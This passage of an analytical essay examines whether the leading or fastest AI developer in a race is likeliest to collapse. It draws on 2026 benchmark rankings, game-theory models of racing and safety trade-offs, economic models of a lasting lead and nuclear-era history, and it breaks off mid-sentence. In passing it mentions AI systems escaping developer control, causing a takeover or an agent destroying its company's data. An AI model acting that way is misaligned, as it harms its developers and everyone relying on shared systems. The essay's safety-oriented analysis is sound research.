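# AI races and the risk to the leader: whether the fastest developer is the likeliest to collapse

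## What the claim says and what counts as collapse

An AI race is a competition between teams to be the first to develop advanced artificial intelligence. The teams may be companies, usually called labs, or national governments. *AI race*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this as one kind of technology race, in which the first to succeed takes all or most of the benefits. With AI, those benefits may be large enough to give the winner a decisive strategic advantage, roughly a position that no rival can challenge.

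The size of the prize also worries people who study AI safety, because a team can plausibly improve its chances by relaxing its precautions, and a big enough prize makes that tempting. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, describe competitive pressure that could drive developers to deploy AI unsafely "despite this being in no one's best interest". Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, class race dynamics as a risk amplifier because the pressure to deploy before adequate testing makes other dangers, such as deliberate misuse, more likely and more severe.

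A more specific claim is that speed itself causes instability, so the developer that advances fastest is the most likely to collapse. This is somewhat intuitive, because the developer in front runs systems that nobody has run before and has more than anyone else that a rival might want to steal or wreck. But the general worry about races doesn't imply it, since a race could make every developer less safe without making the one in front less safe than the rest. Testing the claim requires defining "fastest", "collapse" and "most exposed", which each have more than one meaning.

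### The leader and the fastest advancer

The leader is the developer whose AI is the most capable at a given time. The fastest advancer is the developer whose capability is growing most quickly, and it may not be the leader. Suppose lab A is at capability 10 and gains 1 point a month, while lab B is at 6 and gains 2. B catches up after four months, when both are at 14. Until then, the claim that the fastest developer is in the most danger refers to B, the lab in second place. After that, B is both the leader and the fastest advancer.

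A is more at risk if the danger comes from unfamiliar capabilities, since it encounters them first, while B, which is developing faster, is more at risk if the danger comes from having too little time to test each new system. Even then, B's speed may be less dangerous than it looks, because B is developing capabilities that A already has and can copy some of A's fixes.

A lead measured in time is also ambiguous. If A has always gained 1 point a month, it was at B's present level four months ago, but B will reach A's present level in two months. Both four months and two months are correct measures of how far behind B is.

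Google looked much like lab B in the autumn of 2026. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines a set of evaluations into a single score, its Intelligence Index. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that Google's new model scored 53 at the end of September, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above Google's previous model outside its lighter Flash line. The firm then rebuilt the index, so scores from before and after the change can't be compared. On the new version, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was first on October 27 with 58, and Argon scored 50 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Google took first place a day later with 59 (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). By November 17, Anthropic was back in first place with another model, Claude Fable 5.2.

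First place changed hands twice in three weeks, and no developer collapsed. Losing the lead is common in this industry, so it should not count as evidence for the claim.

Anthropic's score at that point was 65, according to Artificial Analysis' page *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came second. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that Astra scored 5 points higher than its predecessor, which implies a score of about 62, and that Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60. Anthropic therefore led by about 3 points, less than OpenAI had just gained with one release.

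Other tests rank different models first. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reported that Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous models, ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first and Fable 5.2 seventh in the week of November 16. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on their benchmark of commercially valuable work, which covers fields such as chip design and finance. The Arena result is weak evidence about capability because user votes measure preference more than ability, but the GDPx result is harder to dismiss. "Anthropic leads" is a fair summary for December 2026, though the evidence for it is limited.

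The distance to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, is larger. Raschka (2026) measured it in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* on a separate Artificial Analysis scale designed for comparisons over time. On December 3, Fable 5.2 had the top score, 368. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that a public Anthropic model had reached 93 days before that date. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Kimi's gap was 64 days when its weights came out on November 4, and it grew by 29 days because a lead counted this way grows every day that the follower releases nothing. The gap also varies by field. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a wider gap in cybersecurity than Raschka's overall figure for Kimi.

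All these rankings cover only models that outsiders can test, and, as Raschka notes, labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If the danger begins inside a lab before release, the relevant leader is the lab with the strongest internal model, and the public rankings may not show which lab that is.

### Four kinds of collapse

To test the claim, we can define a collapse as a loss big enough to force a developer out of the race or set it back by more than its lead. Four different kinds of event fit this definition.

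A private setback harms only the developer that took the risk. A training run might fail after months of spending, or an AI agent might destroy its own company's data. Rivals gain from this. If lab A loses four months of progress, it drops from 10 to 6 and lab B catches up without doing anything.

A shared disaster starts at one developer and harms all of them. For example, an AI system could escape its developer's control and damage networks on which everyone depends. An accident could also lead governments to close the whole industry, even if it did little physical damage. Among the most severe disasters, Grey and Segerie distinguish catastrophic risks, which affect roughly a tenth of the world's population or more but allow recovery, from existential risks, which do not allow recovery. No developer profits from a rival's accident of that size. The best-known formal model of AI races, by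 Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, includes only this kind of collapse, because a disaster gives every team a payoff of zero, whoever caused it.

An attack by rivals is a deliberate act, such as sabotage, a cyberattack or, between states, a strike on data centers. Good safety practice inside the lab gives little protection against such an attack, because rivals are reacting to the lead itself. Theft is a borderline case, because a rival that copies the leader's model ends the lead without destroying anything the leader has.

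A company can go bankrupt without an accident or an enemy, even if its AI works perfectly, because it doesn't earn enough to pay for it. The relevant speed is how fast the company spends. Of the kinds of collapse, bankruptcy least resembles the end of a project, since a buyer can take over the models and much of the staff. A state, or a division of a rich company, can hardly go bankrupt this way.

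Evidence about one kind of collapse is seldom evidence about another. A long list of safety incidents at a lab is little help in judging whether it can pay its debts, and a shared disaster may still begin at a lab with sound finances.

### Three readings of "most exposed"

"The leader is the most exposed" could mean that trouble is most likely to start at the leader, that the leader loses the most from trouble wherever it starts, or that the leader accepts the highest chance of disaster each time it acts. People easily confuse these meanings, but each can be true while the other two are false.

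Suppose A leads and is careful, running ten large experiments a year, each with a 1% chance of causing a shared disaster. B follows and skimps on testing, running two a year, each with a 3% chance. A's yearly chance of starting a disaster is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, and B's is 1 − 0.97², or about 5.9%. Trouble is likelier to start at A, although each of B's experiments is three times as risky. Suppose also that A is one division of a large conglomerate and B has no other business. If a disaster closed the industry, A's owner would lose part of its income and B would lose all of it. The leader is then the most exposed only on the first reading, that a disaster is likeliest to start there.

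The answer depends on the details. If A runs two experiments and B runs ten, with the same habits as before, A's chance falls to 2% and B's rises to 26%. If A is also the company with everything at stake, the leader loses most, while its careless rival is both the bigger risk-taker and the more likely source. Only the third reading holds if A is the careless lab, with two experiments and a rich owner, and B is the careful one, with ten experiments and no other business.

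The difference matters in practice because an inspector with time for only one lab should care about where trouble starts, while someone trying to change behavior should care about who takes the most risk. The second reading also partly conflicts with the third, since the developer with the most to lose has the strongest selfish reason to be careful.

Hazard is the rate at which a disaster occurs, given that none has occurred yet. With a constant hazard *h* per month, the chance of at least one disaster in *T* months is 1 − e^(−*hT*). For example, a hazard of 2% a month gives about a 21% chance of disaster within a year.

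A faster developer may well have a higher monthly hazard, but it also needs fewer months to make the same progress. If lab A takes ten months to gain 10 points at a hazard of 2% a month, and lab B takes five months at 4%, each has about an 18% chance of disaster along the way. B is in more danger in any given month, but its total risk over those 10 points is higher only if hazard rises more than in proportion to speed.

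### Why careful developers might still rush

The claim also rests on an idea about incentives, usually illustrated with the prisoner's dilemma. Two labs, A and B, each choose whether to be careful or to rush. The payoffs below are invented, and only their order matters. In each cell, A's payoff comes first and B's second.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
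| **A rushes** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets 1 by being careful and 2 by rushing. So A does better by rushing whatever B does, and so does B by the same reasoning. Both therefore rush and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both were careful.

Both labs rushing is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by changing only its own choice. A lab that switched to being careful while the other rushed would see its payoff fall from 2 to 1. Both labs being careful is not an equilibrium, because either could raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by rushing. A race to the bottom is a process in which each competitor lowers its safety because the others do or might.

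Whether real labs face this game depends on the payoffs. Suppose a lab that rushes against a careful rival gets a payoff of only 2.5, perhaps because the prize is smaller or the winner is more likely to suffer a disaster itself. Mutual care then also becomes an equilibrium, since neither lab would give up the 3 it gets when both are careful for 2.5. Mutual rushing is still an equilibrium, so the labs could end up there, but now because they mistrust each other. Reassurance could then persuade them to stop rushing, which it could not do in the original game.

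The table's second limitation, which is more serious for the claim about leaders, is that its two labs are identical. The table can explain why both labs would take more risk than they would like, but not why the leader would take more risk than the follower or suffer more. Explaining that requires a relevant difference between the labs, and a lead could make a lab take either more risk or less. A lab far enough ahead may expect to win even while being careful, in which case the payoffs in the table no longer describe its choice.

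### The premises

The claim needs four premises. A developer must gain noticeably more by arriving first than by arriving second. Competition for that advantage must raise speed or lower safety, which is likely in a prisoner's dilemma but would not follow if, say, customers punished unreliable products. Greater speed must increase the total risk over the whole course of development, not just bring the same risk sooner. Finally, the danger must fall mainly on whoever is ahead.

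The chain of premises changes somewhat with the kind of collapse. For bankruptcy, the third premise becomes that faster progress raises costs by more than it raises income. The argument can omit that premise for an attack by rivals, because a slow leader may frighten them as much as a fast one if they expect it to win. The last premise is hardest to support for shared disasters. If an accident ruins every developer, the leader cannot lose more than the others, and the danger can concentrate on it only in the sense that the accident is most likely to start there or that the leader took the greatest risk.

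## Whether there is a race and what the winner would gain

The debate about what the winner would gain mostly concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of thinking. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) identify four beliefs behind the view that a country should race to build it: that AGI is feasible soon, that a country that controls it while its rivals do not would have a decisive strategic advantage, that the nation's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that some other country is already racing or probably will.

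American officials often speak as though AI development were a race with a large prize for the winner. Arbel and Tokson (2026) quote many of them in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, an article on the legal-affairs site Lawfare. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 makes "dominance" in a global race its main goal. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, has said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means getting AI to act as its developers intend. Such statements are weak evidence that a large prize exists, though they are good evidence that powerful people believe in one.

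### Why the prize might be large

The main argument that the winner would gain a lot is that AI can speed up AI research. If it does, the lab with the best system improves fastest, so its lead grows. People call the extreme version of this an intelligence explosion.

A similar loop could operate in a whole economy. If two countries grow at the same exponential rate, one that is eight times richer stays eight times richer. But *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that AGI would let a country spend its output on creating more labor, which would produce more output. The growth rate itself would then rise, and the richer country could pull away. The essay notes that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth much.

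The military argument is that a country with a huge economic and technological lead could use it to build weapons that no rival could resist. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a slight lead would be enough. On a numbered scale of capability, a country at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15, but it is much less clear that it could dominate one at level 29. Military strength also depends on large numbers of weapons such as drones, which take time to build even with excellent designs. An intelligence explosion might open a wide enough gap, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its own systems, in which case no country would gain military dominance.

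### When an early lead becomes permanent

The most detailed attempt to work out when a lead would last is by Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a February report for the research organization RAND. Sytsma models two economic blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their technology (*x*), in how widely they use AI (*z*) and in their hardware. If hardware is plentiful and any initial head start is over, the first two gaps change as follows:

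- change in *x* = *λx*·*x* + *β*·*z*
- change in *z* = *ρ*·*x* + *λz*·*z*

The two *λ* terms describe what each gap does by itself. They are negative if the follower catches up through copying. For example, a *λx* of −0.14 a year halves the technology gap in about five years. *β* is how much a bloc's technology improves through using AI widely, and *ρ* is how much better technology increases use. When both *λ* terms are negative, the lead still grows without limit if

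*βρ* > *λxλz*

In one of Sytsma's illustrations, both *λ* terms are −0.2 and both *β* and *ρ* are 0.9. The gap widens even though the follower copies quickly, because *βρ* (0.81) exceeds *λxλz* (0.04). In another, the *λ* terms are −0.25, *β* is 0.05 and *ρ* is 0.1, so *βρ* (0.005) is less than *λxλz* (0.0625) and the follower catches up.

A lead can also become permanent in two other ways. If *λx* is positive, meaning that better AI directly speeds up AI progress, the gap widens whatever the other values are. If hardware is scarce, the leader can spend its extra income on chips and data centers that the follower can't afford. With fast-moving capital, this makes the lead permanent when *βμ* > *λx*(*λh* + *μ*), where *μ* is how strongly income raises hardware investment and *λh* is what the hardware gap does by itself.

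Sytsma ran the model with thousands of random combinations of values. The follower caught up in 20% to 24% of runs. The leader became 100 times richer than the follower within 20 years in 39% to 62% of runs, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly capital moved. Permanent dominance looks likely in these results, which depend heavily on the range Sytsma chose for *λx* (−0.30 to 0.50). Since every value in that range was equally likely, about five-eighths of the runs assumed self-improving AI from the start.

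Of the 2,024 runs that reached the 100-fold gap, 1,942 had a positive *λx*. If about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs had a positive *λx*, as the range implies, the gap reached 100-fold in roughly 78% of runs with self-improving AI and 5% of runs without it. In runs where the gap was widening but stayed below 100-fold, the leader was on average only 30% richer after 20 years.

The winners took a median of about 10 years to win with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one, according to a short summary of the report, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*. The follower can use that time to respond. Sytsma tested a strong policy of restricting the leader's technology and hardware, starting when the leader was already five times richer. The policy prevented the 100-fold gap in 93% of cases without self-improving AI, but in only about 12% of cases with it.

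The model covers income but not military power. It assumes that AI works reliably and stays under control, so the gains it describes go to a leader that avoids disaster. Because it compares national economies, it is little help in estimating what Anthropic would gain by staying ahead of OpenAI.

### Leaks and interchangeable products

Arbel and Tokson think the prize is much smaller than officials suppose, partly because the contest has no finish line. The space race had one, which was putting people on the Moon. Better military AI gives a country only a temporary advantage over its rival. To make that advantage permanent, the country would have to conquer the rival, destroy its ability to do AI research or credibly threaten to annihilate it.

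They also argue that the leader's knowledge spreads to its rivals. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI revealed little about its methods, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and the Chinese lab DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. Rivals can also train their models on the leader's outputs, a method called distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese labs of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Raschka measured a gap of about three months for the best open-weight model in December 2026, which is consistent with this argument.

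Some technologies are much harder for rivals to copy. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. Leads in both have lasted for decades because rivals would need factories and manufacturing experience as well as ideas. AI depends on those chips, so a lead in hardware may outlast a lead in models.

A more serious difficulty is that a short delay may matter a great deal if progress is fast enough. A reply to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* points out that spying and copying happen at human speed. If one country progressed at 100 times the normal rate, a four-month delay in copying would put its rival about 33 years behind at today's rate of progress. Arbel and Tokson answer that returns to self-improvement will probably diminish, that hardware and electricity will limit it, and that rivals will catch up once their own systems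 start improving themselves. But a rival whose systems start four months late may stay four months behind, and whether that matters depends on how much changes in four months. Sytsma's model contains the same uncertainty, because its highest value for *λx* assumes that the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up from automated research after rivals copy its work. A lower share would make the prize smaller.

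Arbel and Tokson also argue that AI models have weak network effects, so customers can switch to whichever is cheaper or better. A network effect makes a product more valuable as more people use it, which is why it is hard to leave a popular social network. The changes of first place in autumn 2026 are consistent with this argument, although a lab might still keep customers by being cheaper, faster or more reliable. User data could also create a network effect if it improves a model and so attracts more users, but in Sytsma's simulations this loop produced a 100-fold gap by itself only twice.

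The argument that the winner would gain a lot therefore depends mostly on self-improving AI. Without self-improvement, a lead in AI models looks like an ordinary commercial advantage that is valuable for some months.

### How the prize changes the best choice

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use payoff tables to argue that racing is a mistake even for a selfish country. They start with a prisoner's dilemma and change one payoff at a time. The table below combines their four versions of the game. The numbers are payoffs to one country, and only their order is meant to matter.

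| Version | Neither races | It races alone | It alone holds back | Both race | Best choice if the rival holds back | Best choice if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | Race | Race |
| Greater risk from a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | Race | Race |
| Smaller prize | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Either | Race |
| Benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Hold back | Race |

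The first change lowers each side's payoff from 2 to 1 when both race. The paper argues that a race makes several catastrophes more likely, including AI takeover, misuse and nuclear war, and leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability. This makes racing worse for everyone but doesn't change anyone's best choice, since 1 is still better than 0. Convincing two rivals that a race is dangerous may therefore not be enough to stop it.

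The second change lowers the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not get a decisive advantage. If the rival holds back, a country then does equally well by racing or holding back. The paper says that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true of strict dominance, but racing still never leaves a country worse off than holding back would. If the payoff fell below 3, a country would do better to hold back when its rival does, as in the earlier example of two labs.

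The paper instead raises the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because countries that cooperate could share safety research and verify each other's promises. This produces a stag hunt, a game in which each player does best to cooperate if it expects the other to. With the payoffs in the table, holding back is better if the chance that the rival also holds back is above one in three. If the payoff for holding back alone were −10 instead of 0, because the loser would be conquered, that chance would have to be above 85%. This final version of the game has the least support, since the paper does not address how likely the necessary cooperation is.

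### Launching a system known to be unsafe

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion with a model published in December 2025. Two players are each deciding whether to launch an AGI that might destroy them both. The chance that it is safe after *τ* years of safety research is

*π* = 1 − e^(−*λτ*)

where *λ* is now the rate at which safety research succeeds. At a rate of 0.35 a year, two years of research give about a 50% chance of safety and four years give about 75%. Each extra year helps less than the one before.

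Let *V* be the value of a safe AGI, *I* the cost of launching it and *D* the damage that each player suffers if it is unsafe. The second player gets a share *S* of the value, which Tan expects to be close to zero. The payoffs are then:

- launching first: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- letting the rival launch: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The expected damage, (1 − *π*)*D*, appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares them, and the size of the disaster doesn't affect which is better. Launching first beats letting the rival launch once *V* exceeds *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*π*). But launching has a positive expected payoff only once *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)*π*). Tan calls the values between these two thresholds the "suicide region", because a player there launches despite expecting a loss.

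If *π* is 50%, *I* is 10, *D* is 100 and the second player gets nothing, the suicide region runs from *V* = 20 to *V* = 120. At a *V* of 60, a player's expected payoff is −30 from launching and −50 from letting the rival launch, so each player would rather launch first. Raising *D* to 1,000 moves the region's upper end to 1,020 but leaves its lower end at 20, so in this model a worse disaster doesn't deter either player.

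Tan argues that a nuclear standoff is different because a country that doesn't attack can expect to survive, so greater destruction makes a first strike less attractive. Concern about safety can even make a player more willing to launch an AGI. If a player thinks its own AGI has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 40% chance, the lower threshold in the example falls from 20 to zero, meaning the player would launch an AGI of any value to keep the rival from launching a more dangerous one.

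The argument depends on the rival launching if the player doesn't. If neither launches, both get zero, which is better than −30. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will keep going, but a player might not be sure of this. In the example, launching is the better choice only if the rival would otherwise launch with a probability above 60%. With *D* at 1,000, that threshold rises to 96%. So a worse disaster does deter a player that is unsure whether its rival will launch, and the cancellation holds fully only when the player is certain.

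The model also has two players, with the same rate of safety learning and the same losses in a disaster. Tan expects the cancellation to hold with more players, and leaves differences in their losses to future work. Because the players are identical, neither this model nor the prisoner's dilemma can show that the leader is in more danger than the follower.

### Racing against a rival that is not racing

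Since so much depends on what each side expects of the other, a mistaken belief about a rival can start a race. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) gives two examples from the history of nuclear weapons.

The physicist Leo Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for six years. In 1939, fearing that Germany would build a bomb first, he and Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to start an American program. But Germany decided against a full program in June 1942, because it would take three or four years and use materials and workers needed elsewhere. The Manhattan Project continued anyway. When the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned in late 1944 that there was no German program to deter, he became the only scientist to resign from the project. Belfield thinks the effort may have brought nuclear weapons forward by about a decade.

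Daniel Ellsberg worked on nuclear strategy at RAND in the late 1950s, when American intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles. He and his colleagues believed they were working to prevent a surprise attack. In 1961 a new estimate put the Soviet total at four, compared with about forty for the United States, but the American build-up continued.

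We can't tell from these cases how often countries make this mistake. Commenters on Belfield's essay objected that he had focused on two examples that support his warning, and that countries sometimes underestimate a rival, as when American analysts expected the Soviet Union to take ten years to build its own bomb and it took four. Belfield agreed that he had not shown a general pattern, and he accepts that the scientists were arguably right to start, given what they knew. The stronger lesson is that both programs continued after the reason for them had disappeared, so better information may help most before a race begins.

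Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that countries were not racing to build AGI. Governments were spending relatively little on the most advanced systems, researchers moved between leading labs and countries, and many of the best models had open weights. If they were right, an American effort to beat China to AGI might have led China to start racing. Their evidence doesn't rule out a race between companies, since a lab can gain from being first even if its government takes no part.

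### What a smaller prize would change

A smaller prize makes restraint easier. In Abraham, Kavner and Moon's 2025 model for RAND, mutual restraint becomes stable once the expected harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. In Tan's model, by contrast, giving the loser a modest share of the prize has little effect. If the loser in the example received 20% of the value, the suicide region would run from about 33 to 150, and eliminating the region would take a share of about 45%.

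The size of the prize may matter less than how large governments and labs believe it is, since a small prize that everyone believes to be large could still produce a dangerous race. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to a newly developed AGI. Those who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise attributes an all-out race to the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

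The lack of a finish line also makes safety harder in one way, because the leader never reaches a point where it has won and can slow down. If being first is worth a few months of extra sales, a lab has less reason to cut corners on any one model, but it faces the same temptation with the next. At the 2% monthly hazard in the earlier example, the chance of disaster over five years would be about 70%.

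A smaller prize makes the leader less likely to collapse from sabotage but more likely to go bankrupt. Rivals that expect to catch up within months have less reason to sabotage the leader. But if the leader's discoveries leak within months, it has less time to earn back what it spent on them, while followers can copy the results for less.

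## How a close rival lowers the leader's safety

In both the prisoner's dilemma and Tan's model, the players are identical to one another. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead gives each team its own level of capability, so the model can be used to work out how careful the leader will be and how much that depends on the team behind it. The paper first appeared as a technical report of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and was published in a journal in 2016.

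### The model

There are *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, with every value equally likely. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, interpret capability as how quickly a team could develop the AI if it took no precautions. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI would not cause a disaster. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

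*c* − *s*

The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and only that team's safety matters. If the AI is safe, the winner gets a payoff of 1 and every other team gets 1 − *e*. If it causes a disaster, every team gets 0.

Enmity, *e*, is how much a team minds losing. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with *e* = 1 considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster.

The capability range *µ* determines how much a team can improve its chance of winning by skipping precautions. Skipping all of them adds at most 1 to its score. That would rarely be enough for a weak team to win if capabilities ranged from 0 to 10, but it could easily decide the race if they ranged from 0 to 0.5.

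Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium in each of three situations that differ in what the teams know. The example below has two teams, A and B, with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 1.5.

### What the teams know

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then face the same decision and choose the same *s*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *s* and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so the difference is *es* and the expected gain is *esε*/*µ*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case its AI is now less safe by *ε*, which is an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal:

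*es*/*µ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *µ*/(*en*)

If this is more than 1, the teams choose full safety. In the example, *s* is 1.5/2, or 0.75, and the risk of disaster is 25%.

Now suppose that each team knows its own capability but not its rival's. Its safety can then depend on *c*, and we can look for a rule of the form *s* = *kc* that every team is willing to follow. The most capable team wins under such a rule, so a team with capability *c* wins with probability (*c*/*µ*)^(*n*−1). If it lowers its safety by *ε*, it also beats rivals that are more capable than itself by up to *ε*/(1 − *k*). Setting the gain equal to the loss, as before, gives

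*es*(*n* − 1)/(1 − *k*) = *c*, so *s* = *c*/(*e*(*n* − 1) + 1)

With two teams and *e* = 1, each team's safety is half its capability. If capability ranges from 0 to 1.5, the more capable team's capability averages 1, so the winner's safety and the risk both average 50%.

When all capabilities are public, each team can respond to the other. Suppose A has a capability of 1.2 and B has 1.1. If both choose full safety, their scores are 0.2 and 0.1, and A wins. B could win by cutting its safety to 0.89, for a score of 0.21. A can retake first place with a safety of 0.98, B can answer with 0.87, and so on. This is the race to the bottom, and each step lowers a team's safety only slightly. The race stops when B's safety reaches zero, which gives B a score of 1.1. A can match that score with a safety of 0.1. Ties go to the more capable team in this model, so A wins with an AI that has a 90% chance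 of causing a disaster.

B would stop earlier if it minded losing less. Call A's lead in capability *Δ*. To overtake A, B has to set its safety just below A's safety minus *Δ*, so winning is worth about *s* − *Δ* to B, where *s* is A's safety. Losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. B stops competing when these are equal:

*s* − *Δ* = (1 − *e*)*s*, so *s* = *Δ*/*e*

A leader with *Δ* greater than *e* can choose full safety. To find the overall risk, we need to average over the leads that might occur. In the example, 11% of races have a lead above 1, and the leader is perfectly safe in those. The remaining races contribute an average safety of

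∫₀¹ *Δ* · 2(1.5 − *Δ*)/1.5² d*Δ* ≈ 0.37

The total is 0.48, so the risk is about 52%.

The table shows the chance that the winner's AI causes a disaster in two races and on average. A's capability is 1.2 in both races, and only B's differs.

| What teams know | B has 1.1 | B has 0.1 | Average of all races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Their own capability | 40% | 40% | 50% |
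| Every team's capability | 90% | 0% | 52% |

Learning about the rival barely changes the average risk in this example, but it concentrates the danger in close races, because A is reckless when B is close and perfectly careful when B is far behind.

### How safe the leader is

With public information and *e* = 1, a lead of 0.1 gives 10% safety and a lead of 0.5 gives 50%. The leader's capability matters only through the size of its lead, so teams with capabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 behave the same way as teams with 1.2 and 1.1.

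The model by Armstrong and colleagues gives weak support to the idea that trouble starts at the leader. With public information, the most capable team always wins, and any disaster starts at the winning team. The support is weak because Armstrong and colleagues assume the second point by ruling out a disaster at a losing team.

The other readings of "most exposed" are weaker. A disaster leaves every team with nothing, so the leader's loss is larger only because it would otherwise have received a payoff of 1, while the others would have received 1 − *e*.

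The leader doesn't accept the highest risk either. When B stops competing, its safety is A's safety minus *Δ*, so B is always less careful than A in a close race. For example, with *e* = 0.5 and a lead of 0.3, A's safety is 60% and B's is 30%. B's recklessness never causes a disaster directly, because B doesn't win, but it forces A to cut corners. B's lower safety at least matches the laboratory result in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), where participants who were behind tended more towards the unsafe option.

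When teams know only their own capability, weaker teams take more risk. In the example, a team with a capability of 0.2 chooses 10% safety and has a 13% chance of winning, while a team with a capability of 1.4 chooses 70% safety and has a 93% chance. The stronger team expects to win without cutting corners. A disaster is most likely when all the teams are weak, because whichever team wins will have chosen low safety.

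So the model contradicts the claim that the fastest developer is in the most danger, at least if capability means potential speed. The fastest team is the safest when it is far enough ahead. But a follower that is catching up shortens the lead, which makes the leader less careful. In the first section's example of labs A and B, A would become more dangerous as B approached, even though A never sped up.

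### Enmity, rivals and the value of ignorance

When *µ* is smaller than *e*, the formulas for the average risk are fairly simple:

- no information: 1 − *µ*/(*en*)
- own capability known: 1 − *nµ*/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1))
- all capabilities known: 1 − *µ*/(*e*(*n* + 1))

All three approach 100% as *µ* approaches zero, since cutting corners is then the only way to win. The table below includes the extra terms that some of the formulas gain for larger *µ*. Each row after the first changes one number in the example.

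| | Nothing known | Own capability known | All known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Enmity of 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Capabilities from 0 to 5 | 0% | 5% | 19% |

Lower enmity makes every case safer. Armstrong and colleagues think that people can reduce enmity, for instance by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. Bova and colleagues also studied a "windfall clause", under which firms promise to donate part of any enormous profits from AI. If the winner gives away half of the prize, and the teams consider the donation 40% as bad as a disaster, an enmity of 1 falls to an effective 0.625. A leader with a lead of 0.5 would then choose 80% safety instead of 50%. This works only if the firms believe that the winner will pay, which may be hard to ensure if winning makes it very powerful.

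Adding teams usually increases the risk, but it can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities from 0 to 5, the risk is 3% for two teams and about 1% for five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to be the best of five than the best of two.

Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams don't know whether they are ahead or behind, because they can't tell whether they need to cut corners. Keeping capabilities private, so that each team knows only its own, also helps when enmity is high, particularly if capabilities vary a lot. When capabilities range from 0 to 5, public information is dangerous whenever the two teams are close, while private information is dangerous only when both are weak, which is less likely. At an enmity of 0.5 in the original example, however, public information is slightly safer than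 private.

It isn't obvious how anyone could use this result, because most of the benefit in the original example comes from teams not knowing their own capability, and a lab can hardly choose to forget that. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that the no-information case was close to reality, because organizations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Labs in 2026 know much more, including a lot about their rivals' released models, so their situation is probably between the private-information and public-information cases.

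### If a small lead doesn't settle the race

The model also assumes that the highest score always wins, however small the difference. Real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the model and applied it to two states developing a dangerous military technology. If the states' scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first state wins with probability

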